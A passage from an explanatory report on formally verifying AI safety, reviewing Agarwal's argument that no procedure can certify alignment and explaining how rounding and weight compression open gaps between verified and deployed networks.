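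The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because advocates define the guarantee relative to a world model. The dispute is about how accurate such models can become. When the relevant world is software, such as a payment system with a refund limit, the model can be nearly exact and a proof is useful. No comparable model exists for a patient's body or for how someone will act on a persuasive answer. A safety case can use proof for claims about such software and other evidence for claims about people.

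Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, makes the stronger objection that no procedure can certify alignment, meaning correct behaviour under a formal definition, over open-ended inputs. Such a procedure would have to be sound (never certifying a misaligned system), complete (never rejecting an aligned one), and able to finish in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the system. Agarwal argues that any two of these are possible together, but not all three.

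The first of Agarwal's two theorems rests on the difficulty of checking networks. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, and no algorithm can decide such properties for systems that can run any computer program. Agarwal accepts that the second result doesn't apply to deployed language models, because they have fixed input length and limited precision. NP-completeness rules out only a fast procedure that works for every network, and only if P differs from NP, as most computer scientists believe. A developer needs a proof for just one network and can design that network to be easy to check, as Leino and colleagues do.

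According to the second theorem, a fast procedure can examine only finitely many inputs, so some misaligned system will match an aligned one on all of them. But the proof assumes that the procedure can only send inputs and read outputs, while Agarwal's definition gives it the system itself. A Lipschitz certificate is computed from the weights and covers infinitely many inputs with one short calculation. In the paper's own example, the system outputs 1 when its input exceeds a hidden threshold θ, and it is aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Anyone who can read θ can check this with one comparison. Even without access to θ, a single query at 0.05 separates the paper's aligned system, with θ = 0.04, from its misaligned one, with θ = 0.06.

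The theorem also assumes that two systems can agree on any finite set of inputs and still differ in alignment. This assumption fails for a model with a fixed vocabulary and input length, because it has finitely many inputs, and two systems that agree on all of them are the same function and must get the same score. The exception matters little in practice, because no one could test 10⁴⁷⁰¹ prompts. The result is therefore strongest for outside assessors who can only query a general model, and for them it agrees with what the sampling bounds already implied. It does not rule out output bounds, fixed formats, or networks built for certification.

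Agarwal also tested a small network with two inputs. A sound method proved a safety property on up to 49 per cent of the intended region but could not prove it for the whole region. The network was correct at only 95 per cent of the test points, so the property may be false somewhere in the region, in which case no sound method could have certified all of it. Agarwal's practical advice still holds despite these problems: a safety claim should state which of the three requirements it gives up, what the remaining guarantee covers and what it leaves out.

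### Real numbers and deployed numbers

Agarwal adds that the verified network has to match the deployed one, and often it does not. Most proofs treat the network's values as real numbers with unlimited digits, while computers round every result. One common 16-bit format for language models keeps only eight binary digits, so 256 + 1 rounds to 256. A unit that computes

max(0, (x + 256) − 256)

returns x in exact arithmetic, for any x from 0 to 1, but 0 in this format. A verifier that uses real numbers could correctly prove that an alarm score is at least 0.5 whenever x is at least 0.5, and the deployed alarm would stay silent.

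The order of operations also matters, because rounding in low-precision arithmetic can make (256 + 1) − 256 equal 0, while (256 − 256) + 1 is 1. Chips that add many numbers in parallel may vary the order, so the same prompt can get slightly different scores on different runs. Operators often compress a model's weights to eight or four bits to save memory, and a proof about the original weights does not cover the compressed ones. An attacker can search for inputs where the original and compressed models disagree.

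A developer can close the gap by limiting the rounding error and leaving a margin for it. If rounding moves each score by at most 0.01, it reduces the lead of the top class by at most 0.02. The certificate of the earlier digit with a lead of 1.4 shrinks only from 0.99 to 0.98, but a digit with a lead of 0.03 loses two thirds of its certificate. The difficult part is proving the limit of 0.01, because errors can grow as they pass from layer to layer.

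Sampling avoids the problem if the test runs the same build, at the same precision, as the public service. The problem does affect output bounds like VALID's, but they have enough margin to tolerate it. If rounding shifts the calculated probability of a 200-token answer by 0.01 bits per token, the bound weakens by a factor of four. For the medical chatbot, the yearly limit on listed answers would rise from 0.04 to 0.15.
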